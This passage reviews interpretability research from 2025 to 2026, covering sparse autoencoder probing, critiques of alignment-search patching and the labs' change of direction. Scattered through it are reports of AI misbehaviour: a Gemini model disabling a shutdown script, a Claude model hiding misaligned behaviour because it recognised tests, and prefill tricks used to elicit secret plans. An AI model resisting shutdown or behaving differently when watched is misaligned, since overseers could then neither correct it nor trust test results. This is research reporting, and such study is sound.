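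$$d_i = \big|\,\text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{positive}) - \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{negative})\,\big|$$

Then they fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the top 16 or 128. The five rival methods used the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which copies the answer from the most similar training examples
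- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The measure was again the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5.

With so many datasets and methods, sparse probes would win sometimes by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether a researcher who already had the five rivals would gain anything by adding sparse probes. They called this the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, the researcher tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on separate test data. The value of sparse probes is then

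$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of rivals and sparse probes}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of rivals})$$

where "best" always means best on the validation data. Their forum summary, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, shows why this matters. Kantamneni and Engels had at first thought that sparse probes were winning on some very noisy datasets. But they had picked the winners by test score, and when they used validation scores instead, they could not reliably tell which method would win.

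| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Result for sparse probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced examples) | Quiver | Selected on 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight fall in average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
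| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One sparse probe against logistic regression | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
| Shifted data | Altered test examples on 8 datasets | One sparse probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The team could not use the quiver in the last two conditions, because the validation data would have been mislabelled or unlike the test data. In the harder conditions, a sparse probe had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets, so the quiver did select sparse probes, but they did no better on the test data.

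A forum commenter objected that the team had used one layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a few clean latents at layer 12 but only through many weak clues at layer 20, which a dense probe can combine but a sparse one cannot. The team had chosen layer 20 because the rival methods did best there. Someone replying in the thread agreed that this favoured dense probes somewhat, but expected it to make little difference. The team had also used test scores to choose the autoencoders and the number of latents, which slightly favoured the sparse probes.

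### A latent that knew only English

In one of the shifted datasets, the task is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The training sentences are in English and the shifted test sentences are in French. A single latent scored 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. Kantamneni and colleagues tried translations of the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English one and not active at all on the French one. Not every latent is limited to one language, since Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent had worked across several. The "living room" latent detected the English phrase very well, but the researchers needed one that detected the idea of a living room.

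They also checked whether the sparse probes had relied on accidental patterns. For three of the shifted tasks, they had one language model describe the top eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance. For "living room", the second model ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a latent for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top-ranked latent improved the shifted score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. On the third task, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the score fell.

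These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so accidental patterns were a minor problem. The main problem was that relevant latents did not carry over to the new data.

### Early successes that simpler methods matched

Several results at first seemed to favour autoencoders. On a dataset for classifying texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT, a single latent scored 0.82. That latent was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. Nanda then suggested running the ordinary logistic regression probe over a large collection of general text to see where it was most active. The probe was also most active on punctuation, so this check would have exposed the flaw without an autoencoder.

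Another latent helped find errors in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. The latent was active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activity conflicted with the labels were mislabelled. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also found errors of this kind.

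On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single latent did better than a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy on the full set with corrected labels, so a classifier that did better on the mislabelled sentences must have done worse on the rest.

The third case concerned probes that use the whole text instead of the last token. Anthropic's classifiers had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this, the share of datasets on which sparse probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the rival methods were still using only the last token. Anthropic had also taken the highest value of each number in the raw activations, but those numbers have no individual meaning, and this worked poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a rival that learns which tokens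 matter:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ is the direction that detects the concept, and $q$ is a second learned direction that determines how much each token counts. When the comparison included this probe, the sparse probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. The paper describes 60 datasets for this experiment, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The rise and fall may therefore depend on only a few datasets.

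Newer autoencoders did not clearly help either. The team compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win". They still thought the best case for autoencoders was work such as finding flaws in datasets, which existing tools, including Neuronpedia's descriptions, made much easier. A dense probe might also miss a flaw that was only its second or third most important clue, because it has only one direction to inspect.

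### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

Google DeepMind published its post seven months after the same team released Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for some task people cared about. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, whether or not the model complied.

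The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless instructions from another. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to trick a model into complying. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, including harmless prompts that sounded toxic, and used jailbreaks absent from the training set. The team also added instructions that made a harmful text innocuous. The training set used requests to count the words in the text, for example, and the shifted test set used requests to put the text in capitals. A probe that had learned only to spot nasty words or familiar jailbreaks would therefore fail.

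The dense probe, applied to layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes using a single latent could not fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 latents was nearly perfect on data like its training data but clearly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

They wondered whether their autoencoders were to blame, because they had trained them on general text instead of conversations. Training new ones on chat data helped, and so did fine-tuning the old ones, which was easier. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. The team then tried:

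- starting the fine-tuning from different versions of the autoencoder
- resetting some latents so that they could learn concepts specific to chat
- adding the probe's own training prompts to the autoencoder's training data
- choosing latents with a sparsity penalty instead of by differences in average activity

None of these made a clear difference. Taking each latent's highest value across the prompt, which had helped Anthropic, gave only a small advantage. Smith and colleagues suspected that Gemma already gathers the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's turn.

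The team also ran a test that did not depend on using few latents, training a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This probe's AUC was lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, by 0.0018 on ordinary test data and 0.048 on the shifted set (0.039 after fine-tuning), because the autoencoder had discarded information the probe needed. On the shifted set, the probe on the original activations ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in a thousand, compared with about one in twenty for the probe on the reconstructions.

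The autoencoders did help clean the data. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and several other formatting differences. The corrections slightly favoured the dense probe in the final comparison, because it was trained on data that the autoencoder had helped to clean.

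### The decision to change priorities

Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited the MIT study, AxBench, and a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge by adjusting latents. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat sparse ones at detecting deceptive behaviour. Most successes that included a clear comparison with simpler methods seemed niche, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

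The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and speculated that the field had over-invested in the method. It planned to work on comparing versions of a model, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on reasoning models. Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to help with investigating puzzling behaviour and welcomed attempts to fix known flaws, but they thought researchers should spend much less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

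The post also identified a problem with average interpretability scores that random baselines had not shown. The usual average counts every latent equally, however often it is active. An autoencoder could perfectly rebuild an activation of $N$ numbers using only $N$ meaningless latents, while each of its many other latents responded to a particular pair of words. Its average score would be excellent because word pairs are easy to describe. Smith and colleagues recommended weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

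They also tried to remove latents that were active on more than about a tenth of tokens, which were often hard to interpret. If $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, the usual sparsity penalty is $\lambda \sum_i \omega_i$. It depends only on the total, so a few latents can be active very often as long as others are active rarely. The new penalty was

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i \left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

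The extra term grows with the square of the frequency, and the constant $\omega_0$ sets the frequency at which it starts to dominate. The new penalty removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstruction modestly worse. One reader worried that these latents might represent something real that does not divide into rare concepts, so splitting them up could make the autoencoder less faithful to the model. The team found this plausible and did not claim that the new penalty was better overall.

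### Whether a perfect autoencoder would have won

The exchange that Sam Marks copied to LessWrong began on Twitter with Tom McGrath of Goodfire, who valued unsupervised learning as "the only way to actually learn something new". Nanda replied that finding unknown concepts was still promising, but that the team had tested the stronger hopes for sparse autoencoders. He argued that a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts should have done better at probing.

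Marks, who works at Anthropic, disagreed, arguing that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if the autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing. In Marks's view, the experiment had tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the autoencoder was.

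Both teams had partly accepted this. Kantamneni and colleagues listed it among their limitations. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become much less sure that even an optimal autoencoder should win, and they offered several explanations for the failure: harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, the relevant latents might be blurred or missing, or accidental patterns might have latents just as clean as the relevant ones. The last explanation would apply even to a perfect autoencoder, because it would also have clean latents for accidental patterns such as question marks.

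A reader of the Google DeepMind post extended the first explanation, suggesting that the model might have its own concept of harmful intent, "schmarmful", that agrees with the dataset's labels 98% of the time. An autoencoder that correctly found this concept would still score lower than a probe trained on the labels. As a fairer test, the reader suggested predicting what the model itself will do, such as whether it will refuse.

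Nanda told Marks that the probing result was only one reason for the change of mind. Attempts to use SAEs for several practical tasks had also failed. Known flaws had accumulated, including missing concepts, low sensitivity and absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific one covers. The few successes seemed contrived or concerned discovery. Nanda wrote that "if SAEs are awesome, it really should not be this hard" to find good uses for them. Nanda would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse in the probing tests, but thought that such a large gap meant they had failed to find the right concepts.

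Marks found much of this reasonable but thought that some of the evidence counted against interpretability as a whole. Poor reconstruction is a fault of autoencoders in particular. But Marks thought that when a linear probe beats autoencoders, this shows that a useful task can be done without interpretability, because someone who uses a probe only as a classifier never looks at what its direction means. People often count such a result as a win for one interpretability method over another instead. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the post, had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly, but also thought that autoencoders had achieved little for the effort invested in them.

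Marks's objection holds for the sparse probes but not for the probe on reconstructed activations. A perfect autoencoder would reconstruct the activations exactly, so that probe would perform as well as one on the originals. The drop of 0.048 is therefore evidence against these autoencoders, though it explains only part of the failure.

Later evidence from artificial data also counts against current autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from a set of features and uses those same features as labels, so a perfect autoencoder would have a latent for each one. Linear probes reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The probes had the advantage of labels, but a perfect autoencoder would not have needed labels to recover the features.

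Marks proposed a test that would be fairer to interpretability, in which people read descriptions of the latents and decide which ones a probe may use. The MIT team tried something similar, using a language model instead of people to prune irrelevant latents, but it helped only a little.

### Clustering, and concepts without labels

In reply to Marks, Rajamanoharan described autoencoders as a neat way to make partial sense of activations, more like clustering than a method for finding the model's "true representational directions". Clustering can give a quick first impression of unfamiliar data, but it often leaves things out or draws boundaries in odd places. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably test it better. Rajamanoharan thought autoencoders could still be useful for generating hypotheses, but did not know whether they did this better than methods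 that need no access to the model's internals.

On this view, we should expect sparse autoencoders to lose to a probe trained on labelled data. Accepting it also means giving up hope of a complete list of the model's concepts, as Marks recognised in reply.

They still disagreed about where the value of interpretability lies. Marks attributed only about 35% of it to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. Marks's example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies, trained on data in which profession and gender always went together. Marks and colleagues had found the latents related to gender and switched them off, without using any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words also worked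 well. Marks conceded that the task had been easier than it seemed, but thought the general argument still held. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

### The defence based on unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025; published by ICML in 2026) turned the point about discovery into a general defence of autoencoders. Autoencoders had lost in tests where the researcher names a concept at the start, then detects it, steers towards it or removes it. Their best successes came when the researcher began with a question and used the autoencoder to find a concept that answered it.

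In one success, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Anthropic researchers used a related method to study how Claude writes a rhyming couplet. After the first line, which ended in "grab it", they found an active unit for "rabbit", which suggested that the model was planning the end of the next line, and they confirmed this by intervening on the model.

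An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work. A latent that is active on only half the headlines about protests is a poor detector of protests, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that protests matter, and the researcher can then check by relabeling all the headlines.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits most of the evidence, but it does not show that autoencoders are the best tool for discovery. A logistic regression probe could also have discovered the punctuation flaw in the ChatGPT dataset. Marks gave another example from an Anthropic exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using an autoencoder. The headline study is stronger evidence for autoencoders because it compared them with several other methods, although Movva led that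 study and co-wrote the defence.

Peng and colleagues noted that autoencoders' results on known concepts were improving, and they did not claim that autoencoders must always underperform there. They also acknowledged the view that acting on known concepts matters most. A company that wants to detect harmful requests, for example, already knows what it is looking for.

### Probing results since the post

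An OpenAI study reached the opposite result within weeks. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that sparse autoencoder probes beat probes on raw activations when little computing power was available at the time of use. They wrote in their forum summary that this held in most of the monitoring tasks they studied. When more computing power was available, they got better results by describing the task to the model before probing its activations.

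Positive and negative results like these do not necessarily conflict. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that the studies differ in which tokens and latents they use, how they combine them, and which competing methods they include. The MIT team's win rate rose and fell with the choice of competing methods alone.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argued that researchers should keep the idea of sparse concepts but replace the autoencoder. Superposition may prevent a linear probe from separating a model's concepts cleanly. They estimated that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a linear method would need about 20,000 dimensions and a nonlinear one about 920. A typical model has around 4,000. The estimates are rough because the formulas leave out unknown constants.

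An autoencoder computes its latents in a single step. Sparse coding, an older method, instead solves a separate problem for each activation $x$:

$$h^* = \arg\min_h\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wh \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The columns of $W$ are the dictionary's directions, and $h$ gives the strength of each. On artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested combinations of concepts that had never occurred together in training. Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate. Sparse coding with the autoencoder's dictionary did not meaningfully improve on the autoencoder itself, so the main problem was the directions it had learned.

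On real models, the differences were small. These are average accuracies on eight text classification datasets:

| Model | Raw activations | Autoencoder | Sparse coding with its own dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding beat raw activations by only 0.17 percentage points on each model, and both tests used familiar kinds of text, where dense probes do well anyway. The result shows that a sparse method can do at least as well as a dense probe, but not that it generalises better to unfamiliar text, which was the original hope. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not test that on real models because no public dataset held back suitable combinations of concepts. Their own dictionary-learning method also broke down on artificial data with thousands of concepts.

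The MIT datasets have become a standard test for new autoencoders. Chanin found that the test based on them was the most reliable of those in the 2026 audit, although it was still poor at separating versions of the same design. Tests that use a single latent are weaker evidence, since Korznikov and colleagues got similar scores on them from partly random autoencoders. In October 2026, *Shaped SAEs* introduced a design that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layers tested, but improved on them only marginally on the 113 MIT datasets.

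## Limits of learned interventions, 2025 to 2026

The doubts about sparse autoencoders did not settle the older argument about patching. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a patch that fits a hypothesis, and a search with enough freedom might succeed whatever the model is doing. In July 2025, Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a successful patch always exists if the search has unlimited freedom.

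### From rotations to alignment maps

DAS can be described as three steps. It rotates an activation so that the chosen directions become ordinary coordinates, swaps in those coordinates from another run, and rotates the result back. Sutter and colleagues call the function in the first step an alignment map, $\phi$, and allow it to be any reversible function:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{target}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

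This is DAS if $\phi$ is a rotation, and patching of individual neurons if $\phi$ is the identity. A non-linear $\phi$ can also bend the space, which researchers would need if a network stored a variable along a curve. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, does not require linear maps, and some networks store information non-linearly. Potts and Geiger, who both defended DAS in 2024, had helped find an example in small recurrent networks.

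### How the proof works

The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer
- the network performs the task correctly

The team also proved that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail because some language models cannot produce every token in their vocabulary.

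The central idea is easiest to see with one layer and one variable. If the sentences are numbered, $\phi$ can map the activation for sentence 3 to the code $(3, 3)$ and the activation for sentence 7 to $(7, 7)$, where the first number stands for the variable and the second for everything else. Patching the variable from sentence 3 into sentence 7 gives $(3, 7)$. No sentence has that code, so its activation is not yet fixed. If the algorithm predicts "Mary", $\phi^{-1}$ can map $(3, 7)$ to any unused activation that makes the network output "Mary". The same method works for every other pair, and unused activations always remain because uncountably many produce each answer.

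Every patch then gives the predicted answer, but only because the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's results. A rotation cannot hold such a table, because once the researcher has chosen the directions, geometry determines the result of every patch.

The abstract states that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, but the fifth assumption narrows this to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. This excludes, for example, mapping a sentence-completion network to a chess-playing algorithm. Researchers use DAS to find out which of several methods a network uses for its own task, and the theorem implies that a perfect score cannot show this.

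### What the maps could learn

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They began with a small three-layer network that takes four items and determines whether the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal. One hypothesis is that it compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy for this algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, as earlier DAS work had found. It was nearly perfect at every layer with non-linear maps, which removed the apparent evidence of where the comparison takes place. On networks with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

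The team then studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, testing the hypothesis that the model has a variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% on models with random weights. Only the two largest models ever learn the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that answers correctly.

The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

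The maps sometimes failed. In one of five Pythia models trained from other random seeds, the team found no good map, possibly because they had not tuned the training. On the matching task, a third algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm with more than 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, because it could memorise that few, but it reached no more than 55% on 1.28 million.

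### Linear maps, random networks and new names

The simplest defence of DAS is that it uses linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. Geiger, Harding and Icard add in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But linearity is only a partial safeguard. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map was doing some of the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had also found a misleading patch in GPT-2 in 2023 that was linear and used only one direction.

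The developers of DAS had also worried from the beginning that it might find structure in noise. They compared trained networks with random ones in the first DAS paper (Geiger and colleagues, 2023) and in a study of the language model Alpaca the same year (Wu and colleagues, 2023). Random models sometimes scored above chance, which gave the worry some support. Researchers at Stanford were already making this comparison before critics urged it on users of sparse autoencoders.

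An appendix experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports Potts's advice to test learned directions on new cases. Their main tests used new sentences, but the names could have appeared in training. When they used entirely different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear ones did reasonably well. Only the failure appears in the body of the paper, which makes the method look worse than the full results do.

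The matching task shows why testing on new examples may not be enough. Its items are random lists of numbers, so practically every test item was new, yet the map still scored over 80% on a random network. A likely explanation is that the random network passed the items along and the map learned to compare them itself. Unlike a map that has memorised names, one that has learned to do the task can generalise to new examples without relying on the network. Potts accepts that the theorem "seems to cut very deep" because even a hard test of generalisation will not rule out very powerful maps.

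Potts also concedes that, for linear maps, the generalisation test becomes less informative as training covers more of a task. For example, a model that adds two single digits has only 100 possible inputs. Training DAS on all of them gives the strongest evidence that a direction works, but leaves no new cases for distinguishing real structure from spurious structure.

### Implementing an algorithm without explaining anything

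Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to an old problem in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and a program's states is allowed, even a rock could count as running a program. Later philosophers required the mapping to respect cause and effect. The new theorem suggests that this requirement is not enough.

They accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control its answers. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. People usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the child should also manage with arrows, once able to tell up from down. A lookup table built for shapes and faces gives no basis for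 predicting how the system would handle arrows.

This is a good reason to reject the map in the proof, but it gives no rule for deciding which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues think the answer may differ between tasks and kinds of system, and that linear maps may sometimes be too simple. They also understate how well the powerful maps worked when they write that the required interventions "could not even be learned" with reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first item, but the interventions could be learned for the other matching-task algorithms and for the one for names.

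### Activations that no input produces

Even a rotation can put a network into a state it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, studied how often this happens and when it matters. All four authors, including Potts, are at Stanford.

Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. One activation lies at the right-hand edge, $(r, 0)$, and another at the top, $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The team proved that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes always contains the points produced by mixing coordinates in this way.

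Grant and colleagues also measured the drift in Llama-based models for three common interventions: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with a version of DAS that learns how many directions to use. In all three, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. Some drift is harmless, so they did not conclude that the methods were invalid. Later layers may be unaffected by changes in the direction of the drift, or may respond only to whether a value is positive or negative.

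Drift is harmful, or "pernicious", when it opens a pathway that natural inputs leave closed and the researcher wants to know how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that answers "A" when the total of three hidden units is above zero. The researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between their activations:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
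|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, first kind | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, second kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the answer A, but the first works through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. Someone who checked only the answers would miss this.

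Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. The effect then disappears, which they take as confirmation that drift caused it. The same calculation for the second kind of B also removes the effect, although that patch used unit 1, just as a natural A can. This happens because the point halfway between the two kinds of A is not classified as A. Losing the effect therefore does not prove that a hidden pathway was involved.

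A patch can also look harmless in the contexts a researcher tests but change the answer in others. Nobody can test every context, so the team recommends trying the patch in varied settings and reporting any drift that later layers can read.

### How close this comes to the 2023 critique

As Grant and colleagues point out, the effect Makelov, Lange and Nanda described is a special case of harmful drift, because pushing an activation along a dormant direction takes it outside its normal range.

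A second example, in their appendix, comes even closer to the old dispute. A network computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and on every natural input $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so the first two terms cancel and the answer depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Let the target be $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, with output 1, and the source $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, with output $-1$. Patching only $h_2$ gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and an output of $-1$, exactly as if $h_2$ had carried the answer. Grant and colleagues regard this as misleading evidence about the network's mechanism, and think that such cancelling terms are unlikely in practical models.

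Potts and the other defenders of DAS had relied on a similar cancellation in their 2024 reply, though the critics doubted that it was common. The later Stanford paper is closer to the critics on both the danger of these patches and the rarity of the cancellation. It also keeps part of the defence, since whether drift is harmful still depends on what the researcher claims to have shown.

### A version of DAS that stays closer to normal

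Grant and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty for drift to the quantity that DAS minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h_{\text{patched}} - h_{\text{nat}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h_{\text{patched}}, h_{\text{nat}})\right)$$

Here $h_{\text{nat}}$ is the average activation over real inputs that have the values the patch is meant to produce. For example, if the patch is meant to represent a sentence in which the first name is repeated and Mary is the right answer, the researcher averages over sentences of that kind. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small $\varepsilon$ reduced the drift without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

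The team trained the directions on artificial data with ten classes, using a modified penalty alone. Drift fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. These directions also worked better on classes the team had left out of training. Across the runs, drift in training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. This is the best evidence that drift does practical harm, although it comes from a very simple setting.

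Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing drift does not rule out hidden pathways. Limiting drift would also not rule out the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof. A network gives the same answer for all activations close enough to a natural one, provided that answer scored clearly above the alternatives. The map could therefore send each invented code to an unused point very close to a natural activation with the required answer. The patch would score perfectly with almost no drift, so researchers need to restrict the map as well.

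The team also left open how to tell harmful drift from harmless drift in general. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026) takes up that problem and cites the 2023 critique as an early concrete case of harmful drift. One obstacle is that real networks have no known ground truth, so nobody knows which successful patches worked for the right reason.

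## What the laboratories did next, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Goodfire took different approaches after the critiques of early 2025. Google DeepMind kept sparse autoencoders mainly for exploring models. OpenAI continued using them to study why models misbehave. Anthropic moved its work on circuits to transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, and in 2026 some of its researchers joined Goodfire researchers in studying neurons directly, without a learned dictionary. Google DeepMind gave the fullest explanation for its change, based mostly on its own results.

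### Google DeepMind gives up on complete reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of fundamental autoencoder research in March 2025. In December it gave up the larger goal behind that research, a complete account of how a network works. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence and choose a "proxy task", a test on today's models, to measure their progress on it. They try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

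Nanda and colleagues took their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues wrote that a year earlier they would "certainly have predicted" that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

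They also described their 2024 autoencoder work as a case study in measuring the wrong thing. They had judged new designs by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what reducing it would allow researchers to do. They had learned more from practical tasks such as probing, where the results were mostly poor. In the one exception they mentioned, autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though not on English-only data.

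Google DeepMind continued to work on sparse autoencoders. The team still called them powerful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as latents that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place. For questions that were already clear, it recommended building a dataset instead. Three weeks later, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor suite. The team also thought that researchers who already had trained transcoders should use them routinely, because most of the work is in the training.

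The new approach also changed how the team regarded activation patching. The team listed self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a change to an earlier part, as an obstacle to reverse-engineering because it keeps researchers from getting clean information from interventions. The team had also stopped believing that studying a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than other methods. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took precedence, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

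Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that others had reached many of these conclusions first, and thanked nine of them by name, including Christopher Potts, Sam Marks, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt. However, their case against autoencoders rested on the practical tests and didn't mention random baselines or AxBench. The probing result came from their own circle, and the new post's second author, Joshua Engels, had co-led the MIT probing study.

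### Defences of the ambitious programme

Many of the replies were about what researchers should aim for. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues had partly conceded the first commenter's point in their post. They disagreed among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but thought such work was already overrepresented because researchers enjoy it.

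Another objection concerned the proxy tasks. Starting a model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is", works well on current models, and Google DeepMind recommended trying such methods early. A commenter expected smarter models to notice the trick, so success today might reveal little about the systems that matter. The commenter suggested training a model to know about the trick and then testing the methods on it. Someone replied that such models were acceptable for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would reveal much about real ones.

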